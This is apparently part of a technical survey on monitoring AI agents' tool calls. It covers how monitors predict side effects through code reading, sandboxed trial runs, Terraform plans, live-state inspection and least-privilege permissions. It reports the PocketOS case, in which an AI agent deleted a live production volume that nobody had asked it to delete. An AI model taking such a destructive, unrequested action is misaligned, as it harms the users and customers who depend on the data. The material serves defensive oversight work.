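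Crane also complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that the company gave no warning of what this one could do. The first complaint is only partly right. Railway's API page describes an account token, which can do anything the account's owner can, and narrower ones, including a token that works only in one environment of one project. A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion of a live volume. But Railway limits these tokens by the resources they can access, and doesn't describe one that can only manage domains. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

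### Unread, silent or local

The agent lacked several facts that could have changed its decision, and they were missing for different reasons.

| Fact | Where someone could have found it | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The call permanently deletes the volume's data | API page on volumes | Documentation unread |
| An account token can act on every project | General API page | Documentation unread |
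| The volume's backups go too | Caveat about wiping, on the backups page | Documentation unread, and ambiguous |
| The API skips the 48-hour delay | A reply on Railway's forum | API page silent |
| Railway keeps offsite copies of its own | Railway's post after the incident | Backups page silent |
| This volume held the live database | PocketOS's Railway account | Local fact |
| The newest usable backup was three months old | PocketOS's own records | Local fact |
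| Rental companies would need the data the next morning | PocketOS's customers | Local fact |

The first row weakens any claim that incomplete documentation caused this deletion, because one sentence on the API page was reason enough to stop and ask. The name `volumeDelete` was nearly as clear a warning. A monitor could also have blocked the call simply because nobody had requested a deletion.

The case is better evidence that local facts matter. If the agent had read every page, it would have known that the call destroys a volume, but not which volume `3d2c42fb` was. A request to delete an empty test volume would have looked the same apart from the ID, and would have done no harm. The API page lists a call that returns a volume's details, so the agent could have looked this up without changing anything.

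Railway did not document its offsite copies, so anyone who relied on the documentation would have expected a worse outcome than the one that occurred. An undocumented safeguard like this makes an action seem more dangerous than it is, whereas undocumented effects, like those in earlier sections, usually make it seem safer.

After the incident, Railway changed the API so that it also delays deletions by 48 hours. The API page still says deletion is permanent and doesn't mention the delay. The delay later confused a customer, meirelon, who reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that an old volume stayed on the list after repeated deletions, even though each one returned a success message. Railway replied that volumes that still hold data stay for 48 hours. The call's immediate effect therefore depends on whether the volume holds data, and a monitor relying on the page could predict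 it incorrectly.

Whether deleted data can be recovered can depend on how it was deleted as well as how much was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, lost a business's bookings and financial records to a command that ran inside the database. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same kind of recovery, but was told that Railway could not help because its safeguards cover the deletion of volumes and this volume was intact. Railway could reverse the deletion of a whole volume, but not the deletion of the tables on it. A monitor that judged the two commands by how drastic they sound would have rated the reversible one as more harmful.

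### A blank field at Google Cloud

In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost a large part of its computing environment. No AI agent was involved. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's operators used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund. They followed the company's procedures but left one parameter blank. The system gave the private cloud a default fixed term of one year, a default that Google says was unknown at the time, and deleted it when the term ended.

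Google notifies customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper received no warning because the blank field caused this deletion. As at Railway, the safeguard covered only one of the ways the same result could happen.

The private cloud ran across two zones of a region, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) notes that replication within the region didn't prevent the loss. According to that article, a backup with another company saved the data. Google's later account adds that the fund's backups in Google Cloud Storage also survived, and that both helped with the recovery. Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work, and UniSuper was fully back online on 15 May, according to TechSpot.

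The immediate cause was an undocumented default, so better documentation of the internal tool might well have prevented the deletion. This makes UniSuper a stronger example than PocketOS of harm from missing documentation. It also shows a limit of checking a system's state before a call. A new private cloud has little in it, so a monitor that checked on the day of the setup would have found almost nothing to lose. The potential damage grew over the following year as the fund came to depend on the system. To foresee it, the monitor would have needed to know about the one-year term and what UniSuper planned to run there.

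### Predicting what a change will break

In both cases, the damage began with a deletion. An agent can also cause damage far from the code it edits by making an ordinary change. For example, it might change the format of one service's replies so that another service can no longer read them. The first service's tests all pass, because nothing in that service is wrong.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, call the components that a change breaks its blast set. A component can be a service, a library or a database, and the components that depend on the changed part are its consumers. Write s for the state of the whole system, a for the change, and x(v) for whether component v is working or broken. The blast set is then

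`B(s, a) = { v : x_after(v) ≠ x_before(v) }`

The blast set depends on the system s as well as the action a, so an action's blast set is defined only for a given system.

The usual way to estimate which components a change will affect is to extract a dependency graph from the code, a map of which components call, import or read from which others. A program follows the links back from the changed component and marks every consumer it reaches. This method marks some consumers that can tolerate the change and misses some that break. A link can be missing from the graph because, for instance, a service reads another's database table through code that the extraction program can't interpret. Su and colleagues call these missing links hidden channels. The graph also can't record some kinds of dependency, such as when a shorter time limit causes failures in a service that has to wait for several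 others.

In the systems the researchers generated for their main tests, 34.8% of broken consumers could be reached only through a hidden channel. The researchers chose how often the graph would miss each kind of link, from 60% for database reads to zero for declared library dependencies, so the 34.8% describes their simulation. They also tested real Python libraries and packages that depend on them. Of 337 randomly selected changes that passed a library's own tests, 15.7% broke a dependent package in a way the graph missed. These failures were real, but the changes were made for testing and are not a sample of what developers normally do.

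### Two systems that look the same

Su and colleagues show that any predictor that sees only the graph and the change has an error floor, a level of average error that it cannot get below. The reason is clear from an example in which two companies each have an orders service and a billing service that calls it. At both companies, an agent renames a field in the orders service's replies from `zip` to `postcode`.

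| | Link in the graph | Fields that billing uses | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Billing calls orders | `zip` and `total` | Billing breaks |
| Company B | Billing calls orders | `total` | Billing keeps working |

The graph and the change are the same for both companies, so a predictor must give the same answer for both, as with the two weather tools that share a description. Suppose half of all such systems are like A and half are like B, and the predictor gives a probability q that billing breaks. Its squared error is (1 − q)² for A and q² for B. The average is smallest when q is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A program that follows the graph marks billing as broken in both, so q is 1 and the average error is 0.5.

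If a share p of the systems break, the best answer is p and the floor is p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome. Su and colleagues' general statement adds this up over all components:

`average squared error ≥ average of Var(B | G, a)`

Here G is the extracted graph and a is the change. The result follows from the definition of variance, but how high the floor is in real systems is an open question.

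A more capable model can get closer to the floor, and it can correctly report a 50% chance where the graph alone suggests certainty. To get below the floor, it needs other information. If the predictor could see which fields billing uses, the floor in this example would fall to zero. In the tests on real libraries, information about how each consumer used the changed item raised the score on hidden channels from 0.142 to 0.198, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

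The same argument applies to a monitor, with documentation in place of the graph. Suppose that one in ten volumes that agents try to delete holds live data, and that nothing in a request indicates which ones do. Even a monitor that has read the complete documentation of `volumeDelete` can do no better than assign each request a 10% chance of deleting live data, unless it can inspect the volume.

### Trained predictions and plain checks

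Su and colleagues then tested how much training on the effects of real changes improves a model's predictions. They made changes in working systems, ran the affected components, recorded what broke, and restored the system before the next change. They trained a small language model on these records and compared its predictions with those made by following the graph. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of predicted failures that are real with the share of real failures that were predicted.

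| Test | Following the graph | Model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All components, 90 simulated changes | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| Hidden channels, simulated systems | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| Hidden channels, real libraries | 0.137 | 0.198 |

The first improvement is substantial, although scores in the three training runs ranged from 0.537 to 0.611. Following the graph still worked better for links the graph contained, so the two methods complement each other. Both methods scored poorly on hidden channels. In the simulated systems, 85% of the failures that the trained models missed could not be reached by following the graph, and documentation is also least likely to help with these failures.

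The model in these tests had only half a billion parameters, so a leading model would probably do better with the same information. But size may not be the main obstacle, because in the same comparison a simple statistical formula based on the type of change and the links around each component scored higher than the language models.

Training also improved an agent's decisions. Before each change, the agent, a somewhat larger model, listed the consumers it expected the change to break and chose which ones to adapt in advance. On real libraries, training raised the share of affected consumers on its list from 28% to 50% and reduced the number left broken per task from 0.39 to 0.31.

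The researchers then compared prediction with the simpler approach of checking every consumer. They scored plans on 40 simulated tasks by starting from 1 and subtracting 0.25 for each service left broken, 0.05 for each service adapted in advance, 0.05 for making the change, and a further deduction for any checks. Plans based on the trained model's predictions averaged 0.757, and plans based on the graph averaged 0.685. Checking every consumer scored higher, averaging 0.826 with a deduction of 0.01 per check and 0.780 with a deduction of 0.02.

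These figures imply about 4.6 checks per task, so checking everything would stop beating the predictions once the penalty for each check reached about 0.025, a tenth of the penalty for a broken service. Prediction is therefore most useful where tests are slow or expensive, and Su and colleagues derive a rule for when a check is worth running. Running a trial of the whole system only when the predictions gave reason to scored 0.823, the same as running one before every change, with a fifth of the spending on trials.

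The checks in this experiment were easy to run partly because the systems were small and simulated. They also revealed failures that appear as soon as a component runs. A trial run of Google's internal tool would have had to last a year to reveal the deletion. At PocketOS, the useful check was for the agent to look up what the volume contained before making the call.

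## Finding out effects by reading code and running it

Looking up a volume before deleting it gives a monitor evidence that doesn't depend on documentation. A monitor can get similar evidence by reading a tool's code or by running a command where it can do no damage. These methods miss different things. For example, the weather tool's code would reveal the profile update, but a trial run that records only changes to local files would miss it if the profile is on a server.

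### Reading a tool's code

The simplest kind of static analysis searches code for instructions that perform risky operations. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for instructions such as `subprocess.run`, which starts another program. A match shows that a tool's code contains a risky operation, but not what a particular call will do with it. If the scanner found a file-writing instruction in the weather tool, the file could be a temporary one or the user's profile. The scanner can also flag harmless code that happens to match, and it can miss an operation that the program reaches indirectly.

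The researchers tried the scanner on nine MCP servers with deliberate flaws. It flagged both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language it doesn't support. They then ran each server in a sandbox, sent it hostile inputs and recorded its activity. This method flagged all nine, but the test included no harmless servers, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The score may partly reflect what any JavaScript server does when it runs.

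More thorough static analysis follows data through a program, but MCP servers make this difficult. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), developers register tools in many ways, so an analysis program may not recognise where a tool's code begins. A tool's arguments also often pass through several helper functions before they reach the operation that produces the tool's effect. DCIChecker partly deals with this by following calls into those functions.

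Reading a tool's code can't show what an outside service does with the tool's requests. Shi, Fu and colleagues found that 44.4% of the tools in their sample of popular projects mainly operate a platform. This is only a rough guide to how often a tool's effect depends on an outside service, because the researchers sorted the tools by their descriptions and some platforms may run on the user's own machine.

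A monitor also can't learn from the code how a particular copy of a tool is configured, but it can learn which settings matter. If the weather tool reports to its analytics service only when a certain setting is on, the monitor can look up that setting or, to be safe, assume it is on.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) combines reading code with running it. Its static scan looks for MCP tools that might return files they shouldn't, and can flag a library call without working out the call's effects. The system then runs the suspicious tools and confirms a leak if the contents of a planted file appear in the reply.

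### Tracing commands with Caruca

Running a command many times and observing what happens can reveal its effects even when its code is unavailable. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for shell commands and produces a specification of what each command does under which conditions. Programs that speed up scripts or look for bugs in them need such specifications, which people have until now written by hand.

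Caruca first gives a model the command's manual page or help text. The model extracts only the syntax, meaning the types of argument the command accepts and its flags (switches such as `-r` that change its behaviour). The researchers limited the model to syntax because documentation is usually unambiguous about syntax but not about behaviour.

Caruca then uses the syntax to generate calls and pairs each one with different states of the file system, because the state can change what a command does. Without flags, `rm` deletes a file but fails if the path leads to a folder or to nothing. With `-r` it also deletes folders and their contents, and with `-f` it ignores a missing path. Caruca therefore tries paths that lead to a file, an empty folder, a non-empty folder, and nothing. Combining these with up to four flags and other variations gives 8,749,056 configurations for `rm` alone.

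Caruca runs each configuration in a sandbox with an overlay, a layer that captures file changes and leaves the real disk unchanged. A tracer logs the command's requests to the operating system. For plain `rm` on an ordinary file, the simplified log has two entries, one for reading the path and one for deleting it. Caruca also compares the files before and after the run, then discards the sandbox.

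In the last step, fixed rules turn these records into a specification. According to one line for `rm`, if the command runs without flags on a path that leads to a file, the path no longer exists afterwards and the command reports success. According to another, the result is the same when `-r` and `-f` are used together, whether the path led to a file, a folder or nothing.

Because the model only extracts syntax, it can't invent an effect, but it can cause Caruca to miss one. It got the complete syntax right for 116 of 120 commands. For `sort`, it missed three flags, so Caruca would not have tested them. Caruca also wouldn't test a flag that the manual leaves out, so incomplete documentation can still limit the search.

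Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of the 60 commands that already had handwritten ones. A specification counted as correct if it matched the handwritten one on the properties that four existing programs need, such as which files a command reads or deletes. Caruca may still have missed some effects, and the handwritten specifications had errors outside the cases their authors had tested. The one failure was `git`, which needs a folder with a repository in it, and Caruca doesn't create one. This gap matters for a monitor because `git reset --hard` and force-pushes are among the commands whose effects it most needs to predict.

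Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which are settings that a command inherits from the system it runs on. If a command deletes more when a certain variable is set, its specification would be incomplete. Caruca's tracer concentrates on file activity, so it would not show what a command sends over the network. By default, Caruca doesn't test combinations of more than four flags, but this matters less because only nine of about 665,000 calls in a collection of scripts from GitHub had more than four.

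The researchers report that Caruca's tests cover 97.78% of the calls in those scripts, but only 10% are exact matches. The rest depend on assumptions about which calls behave alike. Ignoring the order of flags and treating similar paths and different whole numbers as equivalent raises the share to 18%. Treating all text arguments as equivalent raises it to 94%. This last assumption is reasonable for `echo`, which prints its text, but not for `xargs`, whose text can include another command to run. When the researchers applied it only to commands that print or filter text, Caruca's tests covered 236,048 calls, or about 35%.

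With up to four flags, Caruca took less than an hour on 80 of the 120 commands and would take more than a day on 24. A monitor couldn't wait that long, but somebody could run Caruca in advance and reuse the results until the command changes. Caruca can also test one particular call. CARE, the command checker described earlier, depends on a handwritten list of what commands do, and Caruca could help extend such a list to a company's private commands if they mainly change local files.

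### Trial runs on an overlay

A monitor can also have the exact command run on an overlay of the user's real files and look at the changes before approving them. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a program called `try` to do this. The command reads the user's actual files, but its changes go to a separate folder. When the command finishes, `try` lists the files that were created, modified or deleted, and the user can apply all, some or none of the changes.

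Their first example is a script from a language model that is supposed to clean up the folder it is in. The script finds the folder's name and deletes everything inside. When a user starts it from certain locations, the step that finds the name fails and returns nothing, so the script deletes every file on the machine that the user has permission to delete. Even a complete manual page for `rm` would not reveal this, because the mistake depends on where the user starts the script. Under `try`, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` on the list of deletions and can discard the changes.

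An overlay would also reveal that the file-search tool opens a folder to every account, because `try` records changes to permissions as well as contents. To apply the changes, `try` uses the ones it has already recorded instead of running the command again, so a command that behaves differently each time can't have different effects when the changes are applied.

The delay is small for many tasks. Five scripts that ChatGPT wrote took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under `try` as normal. In the researchers' tests, applying the recorded changes left the files in the same state as an ordinary run. The researchers also report that users discarded changes when a command wrote outside the expected folder or affected more files than expected, and that several students ran whole agent sessions under `try`. These reports suggest that people find the list useful but don't measure how many harmful commands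 it stops.

A trial run can differ from the real one. Inside `try`, a command can ignore some file permissions that would normally stop it, and it can't switch to another user's account. `try` is also designed to guard against accidental harm, so a hostile program might detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it is over.

An overlay's biggest limitation is that it captures changes to files but not to the outside world. If the command sends an email during the trial, the recipient gets it even if the user discards every file change. `try` can switch off the network, but a command that needs a connection may then fail before it does what the user wanted to observe. Only 11% of the tools examined by Shi, Fu and colleagues mainly access files or run terminal commands, the two kinds an overlay helps with most.

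*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language. The shell would run each command in a sandbox and summarise every change to files, including changes to permissions. It would block network access unless the user allowed it, but this choice is all or nothing, so a user who allowed a download would also allow an upload. For finer control, the shell would have to limit web requests to a few approved programs, because encryption hides the contents of a request from an ordinary tracer. The shell could then show the user each request before sending it, but it would still have to predict what the service would do.

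A list of changes can also be too long to check reliably. Installing one software package can alter thousands of files, and a person or monitor may miss the one that matters. NaSh's summaries would group the changes, and `try` has an optional module that uses a language model to write a short summary with the most important effects first. But that summary, like documentation, can leave out an effect. A safer design would use fixed rules to pick out changes in sensitive places, such as system folders or files with passwords, and use the model's summary only for the rest.

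### Dry runs and Terraform plans

Some programs have their own dry run, a mode in which they report what they would change without changing it. This is usually faster than a trial on an overlay. In tests of five commands, the dry runs took an average of 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.26 seconds for `try`. But a program's author has to write the dry run, so it can leave out an effect just as documentation can. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues found that the dry run of `rsync`, a program for copying files, did not include changes to `rsync`'s own log file. For the other four commands, the dry run and the trial agreed. Five commands are too few to estimate how common such omissions are.

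Terraform, a tool for infrastructure as code, has one of the most widely used dry runs. Engineers describe the servers, networks and databases they want in text files, and Terraform creates them. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) puts its market share at 62%. The command `terraform plan` compares the files with Terraform's information about what already exists and lists what it would create, change or delete. `terraform apply` then carries out the plan. This helps a monitor because a small edit to a text file can cause Terraform to delete a database, and the plan normally lists that deletion.

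The plan can still differ from the outcome, sometimes by listing changes that never happen. *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan*, a support page from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, explains one cause. If part of a configuration depends on a resource that is about to change, Terraform may be unable to determine certain values until it applies the plan, so it marks everything that uses them for a possible update. This could lead a monitor to block a harmless plan.

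In other cases, Terraform accepts a configuration that the cloud provider then rejects. On Microsoft's Azure, for example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region, but Terraform doesn't check this. In *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024) found more than 500 such rules for 52 types of Azure resource. They confirmed each rule by deploying one configuration that followed it and a similar one that broke it. More than 200 public projects broke at least one rule, and the findings helped fix four of Azure's official examples.

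A deployment that fails halfway can do damage. In a blog post, the engineer johnoct (2026) describes what can happen when Terraform replaces a resource by deleting the old one and then creating a new one. If the provider rejects the new one, a plan that correctly listed a replacement results in a deletion, and somebody has to restore the old resource by hand.

Faults in Terraform itself can cause errors that are harder to notice. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform applied no changes and unexpectedly emptied the State File*, `terraform apply` in versions 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 could skip the planned changes, report success and erase its record of the existing infrastructure. *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines* (Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues, 2026) describes other bugs that can leave out a resource or delete resources in the wrong order while the deployment appears to succeed.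 A monitor that relied on the success message would miss these errors.

The overall rate at which plans and outcomes differ is unknown, because Qiu and colleagues counted rules and faulty projects instead of deployments, and the other sources describe individual causes. A monitor can reasonably treat a deletion in a plan as a strong warning, but a plan without deletions is weaker evidence of safety, particularly if it includes a replacement.

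### Inspecting live state

A trial run on a test volume would not have helped at PocketOS, because the agent needed to know what the real volume was, who used it, and whether it was a production volume.

The first question is often the easiest to answer. A single call can return a volume's name, size and location, and a monitor could also check when a program last wrote to it. A large volume that a program wrote to a minute ago is unlikely to be left over from an old test.

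It is harder to tell whether something is production, meaning that real customers depend on it. Many teams record this in a label, but a label is also documentation and can be wrong or out of date. A volume labelled "staging" might also serve the live system. Finding recent orders from real customers on the volume would be much better evidence than the label.

A monitor also needs to check the live system, because configuration files may not match it. *RIVA* (2026) explains that a fault during setup can create a cloud resource with missing or incorrect settings and no error message. Engineers may also change settings by hand in an emergency and not update the files. A monitor that read only the files would then judge an action using settings the live system doesn't have.

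Finding out who uses a resource is the hardest of the three. A cloud service has no central view of everything a customer runs, and each type of resource has its own API, so the monitor has to check the right ones. A map of dependencies can also miss links, such as the hidden channels in the study by Su and colleagues. Connection logs can reveal some of these, but yesterday's log will usually miss a billing program that runs once a month. Finding a user gives the monitor good reason to stop a deletion, but it may find none only because it didn't search widely enough.

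Inspecting a system can change it. For example, reading a message from some queues removes it, so another program never receives it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) recommends running any check that could change something on a copy where possible, and then rechecking the state that matters. The result of an inspection can also become outdated. If a monitor finds a volume empty at noon and the deletion runs at five, somebody may have put data there in between.

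The examples from earlier sections show how much the best method depends on the effect:

| Effect | Reading the tool's code | Trial run on an overlay | Inspecting live state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file search opens a folder to every account | Reveals it | Reveals it | Misses it |
| A file search uploads the query | Reveals it | Misses it unless the trial also records network traffic | Misses it |
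| An order update leads to an email to the customer | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it if the monitor lists the database's triggers |
| Deleting a volume destroys a live database | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it |
| A blank field leads to the deletion of a private cloud after a year | Reveals it if the code is available | Misses it | Reveals it if the settings include the end date |

### When a check is worth its cost

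Checking every call thoroughly would make agents slow and expensive, so a monitor needs a rule for when to check. A trial with `try` may take a fraction of a second, but Qiu and colleagues note that creating a single cloud resource can take hours in the worst case.

Suppose that a check always reveals whether a call is harmful, and let b be the chance that it is. If the monitor blocks the call without checking, it pays the blocking cost, such as a delay while a person steps in. If it lets the call run, the expected loss is b times the damage. If it checks first, it pays for the check and then blocks only the harmful calls, which adds b times the blocking cost. A rule adapted from Su and colleagues is to check when

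`check cost + b × blocking cost < the smaller of blocking cost and b × damage`

Suppose that a check costs 1, blocking costs 10 and the damage would be 1,000. The expected costs at two values of b are:

| Chance of harm (b) | Block | Let it run | Check first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 10 | 80 | 1.8 | Check first |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.005 | Let it run |

The 0.08 is the earlier illustrative figure for a tool whose description mentions no side effect. The 0.0005 is roughly what a monitor would get if it assumed that authors mention 99.9% of consequential side effects instead of 80%. That monitor would let the call run and estimate the expected loss at 0.5, when the true expected loss is 80.

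The estimate doesn't have to be precise. With these numbers, checking is the best choice whenever b is between about 0.001 and 0.9, so a monitor that estimated 0.02 instead of 0.08 would still check. The dangerous mistake is to treat the chance as almost zero, which happens when a monitor assumes an effect is absent because the documentation doesn't mention it. The monitor then skips the check that would correct the mistake.

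A monitor could avoid this by checking some calls that look safe, such as the first call to an unfamiliar tool. If the chance of harm is 0.0005, an unnecessary check adds only about 0.5 to the expected loss, but if the chance is 0.08, the check reduces it by about 78. Checking these calls is worthwhile if more than about one in 156 tools with the low estimate actually has the higher chance of harm. The monitor can also reuse some results for later calls to the same tool, which reduces the checking needed per call, although a change to the tool's code or settings could make those results invalid.

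The rule assumes a perfect check, and none of the methods above is perfect. If a check catches 90% of harmful calls and never flags a harmless one, the expected cost of checking at b = 0.08 rises from 1.8 to 9.7, almost as much as blocking every call. Most of that cost comes from the harmful calls the check misses. If it caught only 83%, which is DCIChecker's estimated recall for inconsistent descriptions, the expected cost would be about 15, and blocking the call would be better.

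A second check helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If it also costs 1 and catches 90% of the remaining harmful calls, the total expected cost falls from 9.7 to about 3.5. If it misses all the calls that the first check missed, the total rises to about 10.6. After a trial run on an overlay finds nothing, a second trial of the same kind would probably add little, but reading the code might reveal an upload that neither trial could record.

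## Limiting harm from effects nobody predicted

Even a monitor that reads code, runs trials and inspects live systems will miss some effects. People who deploy an agent can still limit the damage by restricting what it can reach, holding back its actions until the task is complete, preparing ways to undo them, or having a person approve them. Restrictions work regardless of a tool's documentation. The other measures mostly rely on someone to declare what each tool does, and those declarations can also be wrong.

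### Permissions as an upper limit

A call can't do more than its credentials allow. If a tool's only credential is for a test database, the tool might wipe that database without warning, but it can't access the live one. This holds even if the tool's description is false or the monitor misjudges the call. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, so this protection should last as agents become more capable.

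A limit also reduces the expected loss from a hidden effect, even if nobody learns anything new about the tool. In an earlier example, a tool with no warning had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth $1 million, for an expected loss of $100 per call. If the tool can reach only $1,000 worth of data, the expected loss falls to 10 cents per call.

Security engineers call this principle least privilege. It has been an ideal since the 1970s, but most accounts can do far more than they need to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Companies usually give employees permissions by role, because nobody has time to adjust them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software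 can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting identity for the agent.

A permission can restrict which tools an agent may call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists limits on a call's arguments, on the data a tool returns, and on the authority an agent passes to another agent. For example, a $50 cap on refunds would stop an agent from refunding $2,000 instead of $20 because it confused cents with dollars. The cap would also block a correct refund of $60, so a fair test of such limits has to count wrongly refused calls and extra work for users as well as the harm prevented.

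Limiting an agent to its user's permissions doesn't help much when those permissions are broad. According to Salesforce's *General Best Practices*, every call through its hosted MCP server runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. An agent therefore can't open a record that its user can't open, but an administrator's agent can still change almost anything.

People may also believe that a permission is narrower than it is. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, but the same token could delete a live database. Teams often know what a credential allows only from documentation, so a team that relies on a limit should test it, for instance by trying a forbidden operation on a spare resource.

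Finally, permissions control what a call can touch directly, but not everything it sets off. An agent that has permission to change an order's status can trigger the email to the customer even if it has no permission to send email. The weather tool may use its own credentials to update the user's profile on its own server. The user's settings don't affect that update, so the user can only limit what the tool receives.

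### Correct calls with a wrong result

An agent with permission to make a payment can also make it twice. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov examine cases where every call works as described but the overall result is wrong. In one, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

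They sort such failures into eight "anomalies":

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action happens twice | An ID by which the tool recognises a repeated request |
| Missing committed effect | The task finishes although a necessary action never happened | A reliable way to learn the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The system cancels an action without knowing whether it happened | Learning the outcome before cancelling |
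| Uncompensated residue | The task is abandoned but one of its effects remains | A working undo, or holding the action back |
| Premature externalization | An action takes effect before the decision it depends on | A price quote, dry run or temporary hold |
| Contaminated speculation | An action that stands relies on one that was cancelled | A record of which actions depend on which |
| Conflicting externalization | Two agents change the same thing and the result depends on who was last | Something that makes them take turns |
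| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction survives the cancellation | Control over who sees the action, and when |

To analyse these failures, Trofimov and Novikov separate what happened in the world from what the agent's software knows. The difference is clearest when a payment is made twice:

1. The software asks a bank to pay a $500 invoice.
2. The bank pays it.
3. The bank's reply gets lost, so the software records the outcome as unknown.
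4. The software sends the request again.
5. The bank pays another $500.

A refund for a payment that never happened can begin with the same request:

1. The software asks the bank to pay the $500 invoice.
2. The request never reaches the bank.
3. No reply arrives, so the software records the outcome as unknown.
4. The software gives up on the order and requests a refund to be safe.
5. The seller refunds $500 that it never received.

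At step 3, the software has the same information in both cases, and each of its options is wrong in one of them:

| Response to the missing reply | If the bank paid | If the bank didn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | The invoice is paid twice | Correct |
| Continue as if the bank had paid | Correct | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Cancel the order and request a refund | Correct | The seller refunds money it never received |
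| Cancel the order without a refund | The payment remains | Correct |

Trofimov and Novikov class a blind refund as an anomaly even if the payment did go through, because the software issued the refund without confirming the payment. A refund operation that first checks for the payment avoids this problem. Attaching an ID to the original request also avoids it, since the bank can recognise the second request and return the first result. MCP's `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a call is safe, but its annotations have no place for such an ID.

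In the third case, no messages are lost. An agent offers to buy parts from a supplier, and the supplier starts acting on the offer, perhaps by ordering materials. The agent then successfully withdraws the offer, but the supplier still has any materials it ordered. The agent didn't order them itself, so it has no order to cancel.

### Four limits above the tool

Trofimov and Novikov then ask what software can guarantee if it can only call tools and can't see or change their internals. They derive four limits from their definitions, without formal proofs.

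If the caller can't check whether a tool call took effect, no procedure can both finish the task and rule out all the errors in the payment table. Waiting avoids a wrong choice but leaves the task unfinished. A 2025 revision of MCP added experimental "tasks", which give the caller a reference number for checking on a long-running call. If the reply containing that number is lost, the caller still can't check whether the call took effect.

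Software also can't generally repair a conflict between two irreversible actions whose order matters. Suppose one agent emails customers that a sale starts on Friday, and another emails them that it starts on Monday. Neither email can be recalled, so the only general solution is to make the agents take turns before they send anything.

Cancellation stops working once an outsider has reacted. The company buying parts could have protected the supplier by delaying its offer until it was certain. But a negotiating agent has to make offers before it can learn how the other side will respond.

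The last limit applies to a task with several irreversible actions in different services, such as a bank transfer and an email with a signed contract. If the system fails after the first action, it may be unable to complete the second or reverse the first. To prevent this, both services must support a preparatory step in which each confirms it is ready before either acts. Most email servers and ordinary web APIs don't have this step.

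Better documentation can't remove these limits. Even if a tool's description stated that the tool has no status check, the caller still wouldn't know whether the payment went through. The tool's developer would have to add the check.

### Holding effects back

Within those limits, software can delay an action until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by passing every call to a tool through that tool's adapter, a small piece of code. If an agent books a flight, hotel and car and then sends a confirmation email, Atomix lets the bookings through at once because it can cancel them. It holds the email and reports to the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

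One test used 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task had failed or changed. Atomix sent none of them, a system that relied on cancelling actions afterwards sent 400, and a system with no protection sent all 500. Every system delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two established methods matched Atomix's result but needed about 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

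Those 17 lines are a form of documentation. They declare which resources a call affects, how to recognise a repeat, whether the effect is reversible and, where possible, how to cancel it. When the researchers deliberately classed the email as an ordinary action, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. In a separate test they introduced other errors:

| Error in the declaration | Result in 200 trials |
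|---|---|
| Lists too many affected resources | No harm, but more waiting |
| Lists too few affected resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives the wrong kind of effect | 17 irreversible actions released wrongly |
| Omits the way to cancel | 35 irreversible actions released wrongly, with an alert |

Excessive caution only slowed the system down, while omissions let harm through. A monitor that treats silence as safety fails in the same way.

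Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is sensible. In 22 tests with invalid actions, it released all 22 without a separate check, and none when a check ran before release. Holding actions back mainly helps by letting a monitor decide once it can see the whole task.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs file changes on a temporary copy, much like the overlay in a sandbox trial, and puts outgoing messages in an "outbox". It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step looks routine, but the system can trace the message back to the key and stop it from being sent.

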